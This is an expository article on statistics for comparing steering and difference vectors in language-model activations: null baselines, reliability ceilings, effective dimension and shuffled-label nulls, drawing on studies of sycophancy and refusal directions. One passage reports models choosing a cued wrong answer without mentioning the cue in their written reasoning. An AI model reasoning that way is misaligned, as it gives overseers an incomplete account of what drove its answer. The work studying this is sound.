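# Null baselines and reliability ceilings for cosine similarity between activation difference vectors

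## What a cosine between two difference vectors measures

A large language model continues text by computing with long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers who want to know what a model represents, or to change how it behaves, often summarize an effect as a single direction in the space of activations. This might be the direction in which an instruction shifts the activations, or one that makes the model more flattering when added to them. To judge whether two such directions are the same, researchers usually compute their cosine similarity, a number between −1 and 1. It is easy to compute but hard to interpret, because unrelated directions can have a cosine well above zero, and two measurements of the same direction can have a cosine well below one. This is a problem when comparing prompting with steering. A written instruction and a vector added to the activations can both make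 a model flatter its user, and researchers may want to know whether they do so by moving the activations the same way.

### From text to a difference vector

Most language models are transformers, which cut text into tokens (words or pieces of words), assign each token a vector, and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to each token's vector the output of an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and then the output of a small feed-forward network (Zhu and Zhu, 2026, *One Token Can Be Enough*). Researchers call the running total the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is an activation. Llama 2-7B-Chat, which Braun (2025) studies in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, has 32 layers, and each activation is a point in a space of d = 4,096 dimensions.

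A difference vector is the mean activation under one condition minus the mean under another, at one layer and token position. Braun computes one for short-sightedness from pairs of prompts. For example, one question is a choice between 10 dollars now and 100 dollars after a week. Braun appends the letter of the impatient answer to one copy and the letter of the patient answer to the other, runs both through the model, and records the layer 13 activation at the letter. Braun then subtracts the patient activation from the impatient one and averages the differences over 250 such pairs. Subtracting the mean patient activation from the mean impatient one gives the same vector. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, use the same method and randomise which letter goes with which answer, since otherwise they might extract a vector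 for "A" versus "B".

A difference vector can be computed without paired prompts. *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence* (Varshney, 2026) uses the difference between the mean activations for 256 harmful requests and 256 unmatched harmless instructions. But pairing improves precision, because whatever the two members of a pair have in common cancels.

A difference vector becomes a steering vector when someone adds it to the model's activations during generation, usually scaled by a multiplier that sets the strength. The prompt-induced shift comes from the same kind of subtraction with a different contrast. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) take a response the model wrote under an instruction, run it through the model with and without the instruction in the prompt, and subtract one set of activations from the other. Their shifts towards sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B are strong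 at some tokens and barely present at others, so getting a single vector requires choosing a position or averaging over several. That vector is in the same space as the steering vector, so the two can be compared.

The cosine of the angle between two difference vectors is their inner product (the sum of the products of their matching coordinates) divided by the product of their lengths. For (1, 2, 2, 4) and (2, 4, 2, −1), the coordinate products are 2, 8, 4 and −4, which sum to 10. Each vector has length 5, so the cosine is 10/25 = 0.4, an angle of about 66 degrees. A cosine of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Making either vector ten times longer doesn't change the cosine, so it can be used to compare a prompt with a steering vector even when one changes the activations much more than the other.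 *VIAS* (2026), a method for steering a model towards several values at once, uses the cosine to check for overlap between vectors, because reweighting vectors that lie along one axis cannot produce a new direction.

### Signal and sampling error

Researchers want to estimate the difference between two population means, the averages over all the questions of that type the dataset could have held. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (Im and Li, 2025) gives a reason to want this vector. Adding it to the negative activations brings them closer to their positive partners, in mean squared distance, than adding any other constant vector would. In practice, researchers compute the vector from 250 pairs, or 256 prompts per side, and a different sample of prompts would have given a somewhat different result.

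With bold letters for vectors and plain d still for the number of dimensions, the estimate is **d** + **e**, where **d** is the population difference and **e** is the sampling error, which averages to zero over repeated draws. (**d** is not automatically the concept the researcher had in mind. If the short-sighted answer were always "B", the letter would be part of **d**, and more data would only pin it down better.)

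Now take two estimates, **d**₁ + **e**₁ and **d**₂ + **e**₂. The numerator of their cosine is

(**d**₁ + **e**₁)·(**d**₂ + **e**₂) = **d**₁·**d**₂ + **d**₁·**e**₂ + **e**₁·**d**₂ + **e**₁·**e**₂

The two mixed terms each multiply a fixed vector by an error that averages to zero, so on average they vanish. The last term vanishes too if the two errors are independent. Noise therefore leaves the expected inner product where it was. The lengths are another matter:

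‖**d**₁ + **e**₁‖² = ‖**d**₁‖² + 2**d**₁·**e**₁ + ‖**e**₁‖²

The mixed term averages out here too, but ‖**e**₁‖² is a sum of squares, so its terms cannot cancel. Both vectors come out too long without a matching increase in their inner product, so the cosine shrinks.

How much the cosine shrinks depends on the dimension d. If activations scatter around their group mean with standard deviation σ in every coordinate, and each group has n prompts, then in Varshney's model the squared length of the error is 2dσ²/n on average. With d = 4,096, σ = 1 and n = 100, each coordinate is off by only about 0.14, but over all 4,096 coordinates this adds up to an error vector of length 9. If the true difference has length 7.4, two independent estimates of it have an expected inner product of about 55 and expected squared lengths of about 137, so their cosine is near 0.4, although the true cosine is 1. With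 1,000 prompts per group it would be 0.87, and with 10,000 about 0.985.

Ji (2026), in *When Does Training on Downscaled Images Yield the Same Gradients?*, writes the measured cosine in the general case as approximately the true cosine times one shrinkage factor for each vector, 1/√(1 + E‖**e**‖²/‖**d**‖²), where E is the average over repeated draws. Ji's vectors are gradients, the update directions in the training of an image model, but the algebra is the same. An apparent gap between the gradients at two image resolutions was 0.100 in cosine units with 4 noise draws per estimate, 0.035 with 8 and −0.016 with 16. The corrected estimate was about 0.02, so most of the gap measured with 4 draws was noise.

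The discussion so far assumes independent errors. When the errors have a common source, **e**₁·**e**₂ no longer averages to zero. It is usually positive, which raises the inner product. A shared baseline is probably the easiest way to introduce a common error by accident. Suppose a researcher collects 100 prompts for each of two concepts, neither of which shifts the activations at all, and subtracts the mean of the same 150 neutral prompts from each concept's mean. Both difference vectors then consist only of error, and both contain the same error from the neutral set. If all the prompts scatter equally, the expected cosine is (1/150)/(1/100 + 1/150) = 0.4.

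Averaging the shared baseline over many samples mostly removes the problem. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), each concept vector is the activation for a single concept prompt minus the mean activation over the same 152 neutral words. The sampling error in that shared mean should be small compared with the variation from using a single concept prompt.

Other shared sources are harder to dilute. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, found an error correlation of +0.28 between two scores of how hard an image is to learn, because both scores came from the same training run. Kuli (2026), in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels*, built difference vectors for four emotions in Moshi, a speech model that listens and talks at once, by subtracting neutral recordings from emotional ones by the same ten speakers. Kuli then rebuilt the vectors so that each comparison was between different speakers,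 and attributes roughly a third of the apparent similarity between emotions to shared voices. Some of the drop in similarity may be ordinary shrinkage, since each vector then used only five speakers.

Shared error can also lower the cosine. If one contrast is A minus C and the other is C minus B, the error in C enters them with opposite signs. *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026) proves a similar result for a different similarity measure, where correlated noise can make two neural systems look more or less alike than they are.

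### Two reference points for one number

A raw cosine therefore needs a lower and an upper reference point. The lower one is a null baseline, the distribution of cosines expected if the two vectors had no relation of the claimed kind. The upper one is a reliability ceiling, the highest cosine that two estimates with independent errors can be expected to reach. This ceiling is √(R₁R₂), where the reliabilities R₁ and R₂ are the cosines each vector would have with a fresh estimate of itself.

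A cosine of 0.4 between two vectors in 4,096 dimensions is about 25 standard deviations from zero when compared with directions drawn uniformly at random, whose cosines have a standard deviation of 1/√d, or about 0.016. But activations vary more in some directions than in others, and a researcher might reasonably want random directions that reflect this. *SteerCheck* (2026), a paper on auditing steering vectors, includes a null that draws directions only from the eight dimensions in which activations vary most. If the steering vector also lies in that subspace, the standard deviation is 1/√8, or about 0.35, and 0.4 is unremarkable. If both difference vectors are computed by subtracting the shared baseline of 150 neutral prompts, 0.4 is the cosine expected when they are otherwise unrelated.

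The highest cosine one can expect varies just as much. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) reports on a direction meant to capture the preferences of 941 users. When the direction was fitted separately to two halves of the users, the cosine between the two versions was only 0.372. Yet the versions were nearly interchangeable in use. On held-out preference pairs from the second half, they were right 66.97% and 67.17% of the time, and their scores correlated at 0.92. (The direction came from an optimiser, so its errors need not follow the formula for means, but the cosine can be interpreted the same way.) For samples of that size, a cosine of about 0.4 is the most one could expect. If the cosine between the halves had been 0.98, as it is at some layers for the refusal direction that Varshney measured, a cosine of 0.4 with some other vector would mean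 that the two point in clearly different directions.

### Three claims that share a number

"These vectors are aligned" can stand for at least three claims, and the evidence each one needs is different.

The weakest claim is that the vectors are more aligned than chance. This requires only a cosine above a suitable null, which can be very small in thousands of dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.05 is about three standard deviations above the mean of the uniform null, even though more than 99% of each vector's squared length comes from the component orthogonal to the other.

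A more interesting claim is that two vectors are aligned beyond what all such vectors share. Difference vectors from one recipe often share a component regardless of concept, because the prompts share a format or the baseline differs from every concept in the same way. This component is part of **d**, so more data does not remove it. To test for alignment beyond it, one can compare the cosine with those between vectors for other concepts from the same recipe, or remove the shared component and measure the alignment that remains.

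The strongest claim is that the two are the same direction up to noise, and for this the cosine has to reach the ceiling.

With different speakers on the two sides, Kuli's vector for anger had a cosine of 0.65 with itself and 0.60 with surprise, while happiness scored 0.60 with itself and 0.59 with surprise. These values are far above chance, and for happiness and surprise the cosine is hard to distinguish from the ceiling. When Kuli removed the direction that all four emotion vectors share, the cosine between anger and happiness (this time with all ten speakers on both sides) fell from +0.69 to −0.56, so their original agreement came from the shared direction. The minus sign itself means little, because with only four vectors the remainders have to cancel in a weighted sum and some must point against each other. The activations at the same layer did differ by emotion, since a simple classifier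 trained on them told anger, happiness and surprise apart 68% of the time, where guessing would give 33%.

Noise also makes it harder to show that two vectors are related but easier to conclude that they are the same. It pulls real cosines towards zero, and it lowers the ceiling that a cosine must reach for the vectors to count as the same. With few prompts, a researcher can therefore find that almost any two related vectors are "the same up to noise". Varshney recommends reporting such a result as no detected movement, and claiming preservation only after an equivalence test against a margin fixed in advance.

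## Text and image steering vectors compared with random directions

Random directions give the easiest null baseline to compute, because it depends only on the number of dimensions. Zeng, Subramani and colleagues used this baseline in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) on models that generate both text and images. They built one happy-versus-sad steering vector from sentences and another from pictures. The cosine between the two was 0.47 in the middle layers of one model. That is 30 standard deviations above zero if unrelated vectors point in uniformly random directions, but perhaps only three if they mostly point along the directions in which activations vary most.

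### Eight concepts in sentences and pictures

The three models, UniAR, Emu3.5 and Liquid, produce text and image tokens in one stream with the same weights, so a vector computed from one kind of token can also steer the other. Zeng and colleagues chose eight concepts, each a pair of opposites. The semantic concepts are emotion (sad or happy), age (young or old), cleanness (clean or dirty) and chaos (peaceful or chaotic), and the visual ones are size, depth (far or near), spatial position (left or right) and colour (blue or red).

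For each concept they made 100 minimal pairs of sentences and 100 of images. The sentences in a pair differ only in the last word ("a teacher is sad", "a teacher is happy"), and they took the activation from that word. For the images, they generated a neutral picture, used an editing model to edit it towards each pole of the concept while keeping everything else the same, and averaged the activations over all the image tokens. The steering vectors are the resulting difference vectors, one per layer. For a range of neighbouring layers, they computed the cosine at each layer and averaged the results.

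Zeng and colleagues report these cosines between the text and image vectors at the middle layers. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations of the random-direction baseline.

| Concept | UniAR | Emu3.5 | Liquid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.60 (39) | 0.19 (14) | 0.36 (20) |
| Emotion | 0.47 (30) | 0.09 (6) | 0.02 (1) |
| Age | 0.31 (20) | 0.07 (5) | 0.05 (3) |
| Cleanness | 0.20 (13) | 0.01 (1) | 0.08 (5) |
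| Chaos | 0.14 (9) | 0.00 (0) | 0.07 (4) |
| Depth | 0.03 (2) | −0.01 (−1) | 0.08 (4) |
| Size | −0.02 (−1) | −0.02 (−1) | −0.01 (−1) |
| Spatial position | −0.02 (−2) | 0.01 (1) | 0.03 (2) |

Sampling noise doesn't explain the low values. The split-half cosine, measured between vectors built from random halves of the pairs, is at least 0.91 for nearly all the vectors. The exceptions are the image vectors for emotion and spatial position in Emu3.5 and Liquid, at 0.45 to 0.84. Vectors built from all 100 pairs are less noisy than those built from half of them, so even at the bottom of that range, noise would shrink a cosine by only about a fifth. The difference between UniAR's 0.47 for emotion and Liquid's 0.02 is much larger than that.

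### Why random cosines have standard deviation 1/√d

The isotropic null fixes one vector and draws the other uniformly from all directions. Any direction **v** is as likely as its opposite −**v**, and their cosines with the fixed vector cancel, so the mean cosine is 0.

We can find the spread of the cosine by rotating the coordinates so that the fixed vector lies along the first axis. Rotation preserves angles and keeps a uniformly random direction uniformly random. The cosine is then the first coordinate of the random unit vector. The squares of that vector's d coordinates sum to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d. The mean squared cosine is therefore 1/d, and the standard deviation is 1/√d.

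This standard deviation is 0.020 for d = 2,560 and 0.016 for d = 4,096. The argument works in any space. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies it to gradients, where d is the number of trained parameters, and a random vector gave cosines with a standard deviation below 0.00001.

Zeng and colleagues count a cosine as above the baseline if it exceeds 2/√d, which is about 0.03 in their models. Cosines between random directions in high dimensions are close to normally distributed, so roughly one in 44 would pass. They tested seven concepts at early, middle and late layers of UniAR and Liquid, leaving out spatial position because it had almost no steering effect. Of the 42 cosines, 30 passed, compared with about one expected by chance. So the text and image vectors are clearly not independent, uniformly random directions.

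### Cosine and steering success

Zeng and colleagues tested whether a high cosine between text and image vectors predicts that a vector from one modality will work in the other. They added each vector, at a range of strengths, to both text and image tokens, and had another language model judge whether the output had moved towards the intended pole. Their measure, recovery, divides the success of the transferred vector by the success of the vector native to the modality being steered.

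Across 63 combinations of model, concept and layer range, the rank correlation between cosine and recovery was 0.38. It was 0.76 for text vectors applied to images in UniAR, and for image vectors applied to text it was 0.69 in Liquid and 0.47 in Emu3.5. In the other three settings it was between −0.27 and 0.17. Zeng and colleagues note that the correlation appears where the native vector steers best, which makes the denominator of the recovery ratio reliable.

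That may be right, but the denominator could also be producing some of the correlation. Using the transferred vector's own success, without dividing, raised the correlation from 0.76 to 0.80 for UniAR but lowered it from 0.69 to 0.35 for Liquid and from 0.47 to 0.04 for Emu3.5. Only the UniAR result deserves weight, and even its 21 points are far from independent because they come from seven concepts at three depths.

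A low cosine did not prevent transfer. In UniAR's middle layers, the text vector for depth had 85% of the image vector's effect on images, with a cosine of 0.03 between them, and the text vector for size had 73% with a cosine of −0.02. In Emu3.5 the text vectors for size and depth steered images better than the image vectors did (recoveries of 1.44 and 1.35), with cosines just below zero. (The image vectors in Emu3.5 are weak, which flatters the ratio.)

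Two steering vectors can have the same effect on behaviour even if they are orthogonal. Adding a small vector changes the behaviour by roughly that vector's inner product with the direction to which the behaviour is most sensitive. If that direction is (1, 0), then (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same effect, although they are at right angles.

In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) also found the opposite mismatch. They gave models multiple-choice questions and a cue pointing to a wrong answer, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor. The models often chose the cued answer without mentioning the cue in their written reasoning. The researchers tried to make the models mention it more often by steering with the difference vector between responses that acknowledged the cue and responses that ignored it.

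In Qwen-3.5 9B, steering barely changed how often the model acknowledged the cue. The rate rose from 0.47 to 0.48 on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and hardly moved on two other question sets. Yet the vectors built on the three separate sets had cosines of 0.33, 0.42 and 0.46 with each other. Including a vector trained on all three sets pooled widened the range to 0.30 to 0.64, but the 0.64 is between vectors that share training data.

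Nguyen and colleagues use the same baseline as the image study, a standard deviation of 0.016 to 0.020. They note that anything beyond ±0.05 exceeds three standard deviations, though at the smallest width, 2,560, ±0.05 is only 2.5. Even a cosine of 0.33 is 21 standard deviations above chance. They report, without interpreting it, a cosine of −0.84 between two vectors in Gemma-3 4B, where steering also had almost no effect. That value is more than 40 standard deviations below zero.

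Steering did work in Gemma-3 12B, but a low cosine between two vectors there did not mean that their effects differed. Two of the four methods of building the vector used gradient descent to make target sentences more likely, and the resulting vectors had cosines within 0.03 of zero with the two difference vectors. Yet all four methods had similar effects. On the MMLU question set, for example, each raised the rate of acknowledgment by 0.24 to 0.28.

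So cosines of 0.3 to 0.5 can occur between vectors that have almost no effect on the behaviour. The vectors might share a real direction that is irrelevant to the behaviour. Or cosines of this size may not be unusual for unrelated vectors in that model, which would make the isotropic null the wrong comparison. The vectors also came from different layers, which makes their cosines harder to interpret.

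### A constant offset cancels, uneven variance does not

Activations are far from uniformly spread across directions, a property called anisotropy. In UniAR's middle layers, the average cosine is 0.75 between two random text activations, 0.74 between two random image activations, and 0.65 between a text and an image activation. *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy* (Ono, Ross and Saiki, 2026) reports an average of 0.997 between random word vectors from the final layer of GPT-2. According to *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026), Ethayarajh showed in 2019 that vectors from BERT and GPT-2 lie in a narrow cone.

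The word refers to two things, and only one is a problem for difference vectors. The first is a constant offset. Each activation equals **m** + **x**, where **m** is the mean of all activations and **x** is the deviation from it. Two unrelated activations have an expected inner product of ‖**m**‖², because the deviations average out. Each has a squared length of about ‖**m**‖² + ‖**x**‖², so their cosine is roughly the share of the squared length that comes from the offset. An average cosine of 0.75 means that the offset makes up about three quarters of the squared length.

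A difference of means removes the offset completely:

(**m** + **x**₊) − (**m** + **x**₋) = **x**₊ − **x**₋

where **x**₊ and **x**₋ are the mean deviations under the two conditions. The 0.75 is therefore irrelevant to the cosine between two steering vectors. When Zeng and colleagues compared activations directly, they had to centre them first, which brought the average for random text pairs down from 0.75 to 0.17. The steering vectors were the same before and after.

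Centring also showed that happy sentences and happy pictures are far apart in UniAR. The average happy picture is 53 times further from the average happy sentence than from the average sad picture. The two modalities occupy separate regions, but the direction from sad to happy is partly the same in both.

The second kind of anisotropy is uneven variance. Even after centring, activations vary much more along some directions than others. Subtracting means does not remove this unevenness, because the difference vector is made of the same deviations. Its sampling error has the covariance of the activations, scaled down by the sample size, so it lies mostly along the high-variance directions. Real effects probably tend to lie there too, since much of the variance comes from the model representing differences between prompts. Two unrelated difference vectors are then effectively confined to far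 fewer than d dimensions, and large cosines of either sign become common.

### Effective dimension

To see how large, replace the uniform draw with a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and the covariance matrix Σ of the activations. Take coordinates along the principal directions, in which the variances are λ₁, λ₂ and so on. For two independent draws **x** and **y**, the inner product is the sum of the products xᵢyᵢ. It averages zero, and its mean square is the sum of the λᵢ², which is tr(Σ²). The squared length of each draw averages the sum of the λᵢ, which is tr Σ. If the lengths do not vary much from draw to draw,

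mean squared cosine ≈ tr(Σ²)/(tr Σ)² = 1/d_eff

where d_eff = (tr Σ)²/tr(Σ²) is the effective dimension. The standard deviation is then 1/√d_eff. Ma and Li (2026), in *Trainability Beyond Linearity in Variational Quantum Objectives*, derive this for a problem in quantum computing, but nothing in the argument is specific to it. The approximation needs a large effective dimension and gets rough in single figures.

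*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) defines d_eff as the number of equally active dimensions that would reproduce the same spectrum. It equals d when all d variances are equal, which recovers the isotropic null, and 40 when 40 variances are equal and the rest are zero. Researchers mostly call it the participation ratio and usually compute it on centred data. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out that, on centred data, it measures the shape of the spread and not the shared mean direction.

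Suppose d = 4,096 and the effective dimension is 40. The standard deviation of a random cosine is then 1/√40 = 0.158 instead of 0.016, and the two-standard-deviation threshold rises from 0.03 to 0.32. A single direction with 16% of the variance is enough to bring the effective dimension down to 40 or less, however the remaining variance is distributed among the other 4,095.

If 40 were the right number of dimensions for UniAR, colour would be 3.8 standard deviations above zero instead of 39, and emotion 3.0 instead of 30. Age, with a cosine of 0.31, would fall just below the threshold. Cleanness and chaos, at 1.3 and 0.9 standard deviations, would be unremarkable. The Qwen cosines of 0.33 to 0.46 would be 2.1 to 2.9 standard deviations above zero instead of 21 to 29.

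Measured effective dimensions vary widely. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) found fewer than 20 effective dimensions in the part of the residual stream that feeds the next-token prediction, on constrained prompts. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) measured the cosine between what one layer of a Llama model adds at one token and what the next layer adds at an unrelated token. These cosines had a standard deviation of 0.033, about twice the isotropic value, which corresponds to an effective dimension of over 900. The effective dimension depends on the model, the layer, the token position and the kind of vector, so it has to be measured.

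### Covariance-matched nulls on real activations

Researchers can make this measurement with a covariance-matched null. They collect activations at the relevant layer and token position, estimate the covariance, draw many pairs of random vectors with that covariance, and compare the observed cosine with the cosines of those pairs.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, computed such a null for three models of similar size. In OLMo-3, the effective dimension was 43 and the 95th percentile of the null was a cosine of 0.26, close to the formula's value (0.25 one-sided, 0.30 two-sided). In Llama-3.1-8B, the effective dimension was 1.5 and the 95th percentile was 0.90. In Qwen2.5-7B, they were 1.0 and 0.995.

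A null like the one for Qwen is useless because no cosine below 1 could exceed it. The cause is a few coordinates with enormous values, a known oddity of these models. One coordinate holds 59% of the variance in Qwen and another holds 32% in Llama. The effective dimensions are even lower than these shares alone would suggest, presumably because other large coordinates are correlated with them. The problem also affects difference vectors. Qwen's vectors for ethics and morality had an absolute cosine of 0.90, which Reblitz-Richardson attributes to the same coordinates.

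The usual repair is to divide every coordinate by its standard deviation and then recompute both the difference vectors and the null. This raised the effective dimension to 94 in OLMo-3, 89 in Llama and 39 in Qwen. But rescaling changes what the cosine measures, and different repairs can lead to opposite conclusions. Reblitz-Richardson measured how much of a refusal direction lay within a set of moral directions. After rescaling, it was 0.20, above the 0.10 for control directions. After removing the dominant coordinates instead, it was 0.21, below controls of 0.45 to 0.55. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that in such a case the researcher needs a different token position or prompt format, because adjusting the null cannot resolve the disagreement.

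Similar corrections also change cosine results outside steering. Ono and colleagues equalised the variance in all directions before running a standard cosine-based test for social bias in word vectors, and more than 30% of 70 results switched between significant and non-significant. Parupudi projected out the dominant directions in 19 text encoders. Cosine then matched human similarity judgments better in the encoders with concentrated variance and about as well as before in the others.

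The null also changes with token position. At the last token before the model's answer, Reblitz-Richardson found effective dimensions of 9 to 15 in all four models tested, well below those at the tokens of the request. At that position in Qwen, the direction for refusing a request and the direction for judging it immoral had a cosine of 0.32. This is about 19 standard deviations from zero under the isotropic null, but below the matched null's 95th percentile of 0.42, so it is not evidence of a link between the two directions.

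Estimating the covariance from few samples biases the effective dimension downward. *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) gives an example in which 256 draws from a perfectly even 64-dimensional distribution have an effective dimension of about 51. The reciprocal of the estimate is roughly the reciprocal of the true value plus 1/n, where n is the number of samples (1/64 + 1/256 ≈ 1/51). With 200 prompts, a true effective dimension of 40 would be estimated as about 33, which makes the null slightly too wide. That is the safer error, but with a true value of 1,000, the same 200 prompts would give about 167, and the null could be wide enough for a researcher to dismiss real alignment.

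### What rejecting each null establishes

According to *SteerCheck*, the isotropic null "preserves nothing but scale". Rejecting it shows that the two vectors have something in common, but this might only be a tendency to lie in directions where all activations vary. Quigley (2026), in *Matched-Null Testing of Word Embedding Geometry*, calls exceeding it "weak evidence" for the same reason. Quigley studies the shape of whole clouds of word vectors rather than cosines between pairs, but the same reasoning applies. A statistic that exceeds the covariance-matched null reflects something beyond the means and covariances of the data; otherwise, the test can't distinguish it from an effect of the covariance.

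Quigley also uses a null that shuffles each coordinate separately across the data points. This keeps the distribution of every coordinate, including any very large values, but removes the correlations between coordinates. If a result exceeds the covariance-matched null but not the shuffled one, the distributions of single coordinates are enough to explain it.

For difference vectors, the right covariance to match depends on the null hypothesis. If neither contrast has a real effect, both vectors are pure sampling error, and the right covariance is that of the activations within a condition. High split-half cosines rule this case out for most of the vectors in the image study. However, real but unrelated concepts may still tend to shift activations along the same few directions. Testing for this requires matching the covariance across concept vectors, which may differ considerably from the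 covariance across activations.

Text and image vectors also come from two separate distributions. If their covariances are Σ₁ and Σ₂, the mean squared cosine between random draws from each is approximately tr(Σ₁Σ₂)/(tr Σ₁ · tr Σ₂). This ratio is large only if the two distributions vary most along the same directions. Otherwise, the cosines can be as small as the isotropic null implies, or smaller.

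Judging by the table of cosines, the null for text against image is probably much narrower than in the example with 40 effective dimensions. With that example's standard deviation of 0.158, only about one in ten cosines would fall within 0.02 of zero, but five of the eight in Emu3.5 do. In UniAR, three of eight are within 0.03. UniAR's alignment for colour, emotion and age is therefore probably real, though it is harder to say for cleanness and chaos. The Qwen vectors in the chain-of-thought study all come from the same kind of text, so there is no similar reason to expect a narrow null for them.

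A more direct check would compare mismatched concepts, for example the text vector for emotion with the image vector for colour. Eight concepts give 56 such pairs, and their cosines would provide a baseline for this method on concepts with no special connection, without any assumption about covariance. Within text alone, cosines between different concepts can be high. *From Stories to Features* (2026) built vectors for 1,036 concepts from contrasting sets of stories. The median cosine between the vector for warmth versus coldness and the other 1,035 was 0.163, about ten times the standard deviation of cosines between isotropic random directions in 4,096 dimensions.

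## A sycophancy steering vector compared with its own shuffled labels

A null baseline can also come from the data used to compute the steering vector. To build one, researchers swap the positive and negative labels at random within each pair, recompute the difference vector, and repeat this many times. The shuffled vectors come from the same prompts and procedure as the real one, so they look like a stricter baseline than random directions. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan tried this with an anti-sycophancy vector in the language model Qwen3-14B. A quarter of the shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one.

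### Three nulls for one vector

Luo, Liang and Xuan computed the vector at layer 28 from pairs of answers, one resisting the user's claim and one accepting it. They measured its effect on 128 anti-sycophancy items as the change in the gap between the model's logits for the two answers. They compared the vector with 320 draws from each of three nulls: isotropic directions, random directions within the eight dimensions in which activations vary most, and shuffled vectors.

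Two vectors of the same length can disturb a model's output to very different degrees. To compare effects fairly, Luo and colleagues scaled every vector until it changed the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount, a KL divergence between 0.09 and 0.11. KL divergence is a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

| Null | Standard deviation of cosine with the real vector | Middle 90% of cosines | Cosine of at least 0.5 | Draws with a larger effect than the real vector |
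|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | −0.02 to 0.02 | 0% | 0 of 320 |
| Top eight dimensions | 0.338 | −0.55 to 0.57 | 7.8% | 0 of 320 |
| Shuffled labels | 0.577 | −0.87 to 0.88 | 25.3% | 4 of 320 |

The isotropic value matches 1/√d for the model's 5,120 dimensions. The second value is slightly below 1/√8 (0.354), so about nine tenths of the real vector's squared length must lie within the top eight dimensions.

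The shuffled vectors' cosines with the real vector are spread about as widely as those of random directions in three dimensions, and their standard deviation happens to be the same, 1/√3. Cosines between random directions in three dimensions are uniform between −1 and 1, so 25% exceed 0.5 and 5% exceed 0.9. Among the shuffled vectors, 25.3% exceeded 0.5 and 4.7% exceeded 0.9.

### Why more pairs do not help

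Let **d**ᵢ be the difference between the two activations in pair i, let **v** be the mean of the n differences, and let **u** be the unit vector along **v**. Swapping the labels in a pair reverses the sign of **d**ᵢ, so a shuffled vector is

**s** = (1/n) Σ εᵢ**d**ᵢ

where each εᵢ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The average of **s** over all shuffles is zero, which makes it tempting to think that shuffling removes the real direction. But the cosine is computed for one shuffle at a time, after dividing by that shuffle's length.

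The cosine between **s** and **u** is the component of **s** along **u**, divided by the length of **s**. The component is (1/n) Σ εᵢ(**d**ᵢ·**u**). Because the signs are independent, its mean square is the sum of the (**d**ᵢ·**u**)² divided by n². Its standard deviation is therefore rms(**d**ᵢ·**u**)/√n, where rms is the root mean square over pairs. The squared length of **s** works the same way. The products between different pairs average to zero, which leaves a typical length of rms(‖**d**ᵢ‖)/√n. In the ratio, √n cancels:

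standard deviation of the cosine ≈ A = rms(**d**ᵢ·**u**)/rms(‖**d**ᵢ‖)

A² is the share of the pair differences' total squared length that lies along the real vector. With more pairs, the component along **u** gets smaller, but the whole shuffled vector shrinks at the same rate. (The formula also holds when **u** points along a vector estimated from other data.)

The more consistent the contrast, the more closely its shuffles align with it, up to sign. If all 128 pairs differ by exactly the same vector, a shuffle with 70 positive signs and 58 negative ones gives 12/128 of that vector, and the opposite split gives −12/128 of it. Every shuffle then has a cosine of 1 or −1 with the real vector, except for exact ties, where the shuffled vector is zero, so A is 1. If the pair differences are instead equally long and all at right angles to each other, A is 1/√n, or about 0.09.

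A is large when the pairs are consistent, but also when they disagree mostly along the real vector's own axis, because the mean square of **d**ᵢ·**u** is the squared length of **v** plus the variance of the differences along **u**. This is probably why an earlier formula of Luo and colleagues, based on the signal-to-noise ratio, failed. Its predictions correlated with the actual spreads at only 0.26.

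For the anti-sycophancy vector, A is 0.606, close to the measured 0.577. Luo and colleagues then checked the formula on 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, with 4,000 shuffles each. They tested seven layers each for anti-sycophancy in Qwen3-14B, anti-sycophancy in Qwen2.5-7B, and compliance with benign requests in Qwen3-14B. A correlated with the simulated spread at 0.979, with an average error of 0.075. The spread was never below 0.44, and in one case 48% of the shuffles had a cosine of at least 0.5. Shuffles are equally likely to point along the real vector or against it, so nearly all of them in that case were within 60 degrees of the real vector or its reverse. The two models are closely related, so the result may not carry over to other families, though nothing in the derivation is specific to Qwen.

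Statisticians had already seen this with unpaired data. Yang, Hannig and colleagues (2021), in *Measure of Strength of Evidence for Visually Observed Differences between Subpopulations*, simulated two groups of points in 100 dimensions, shuffled the group labels, and recomputed the difference between the means. A random relabelling rarely mixes the groups evenly, so the shuffled difference usually contains a fraction of the real one. The largest shuffled difference was at an angle of 56 degrees to the real one when the groups were close together, 33 degrees when they were twice as far apart, and 8 degrees when ten times as far apart.

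### The length keeps the signal

A shuffled vector can point the same way as the real one, but it is usually much shorter. If all 128 pairs differ by the same vector, a typical shuffle is 1/√128, or about 9%, as long as the real vector. More generally, suppose a component shared by all n difference vectors accounts for a fraction f of their average squared length, and the rest varies independently between pairs. The real vector is then longer than a typical shuffle by a factor of about √(1 + (n − 1)f). With f = 0.1, this factor is 3.7 for 128 pairs and 10 for 1,000 pairs. Adding pairs therefore makes the lengths easier to tell apart, but not the cosines.

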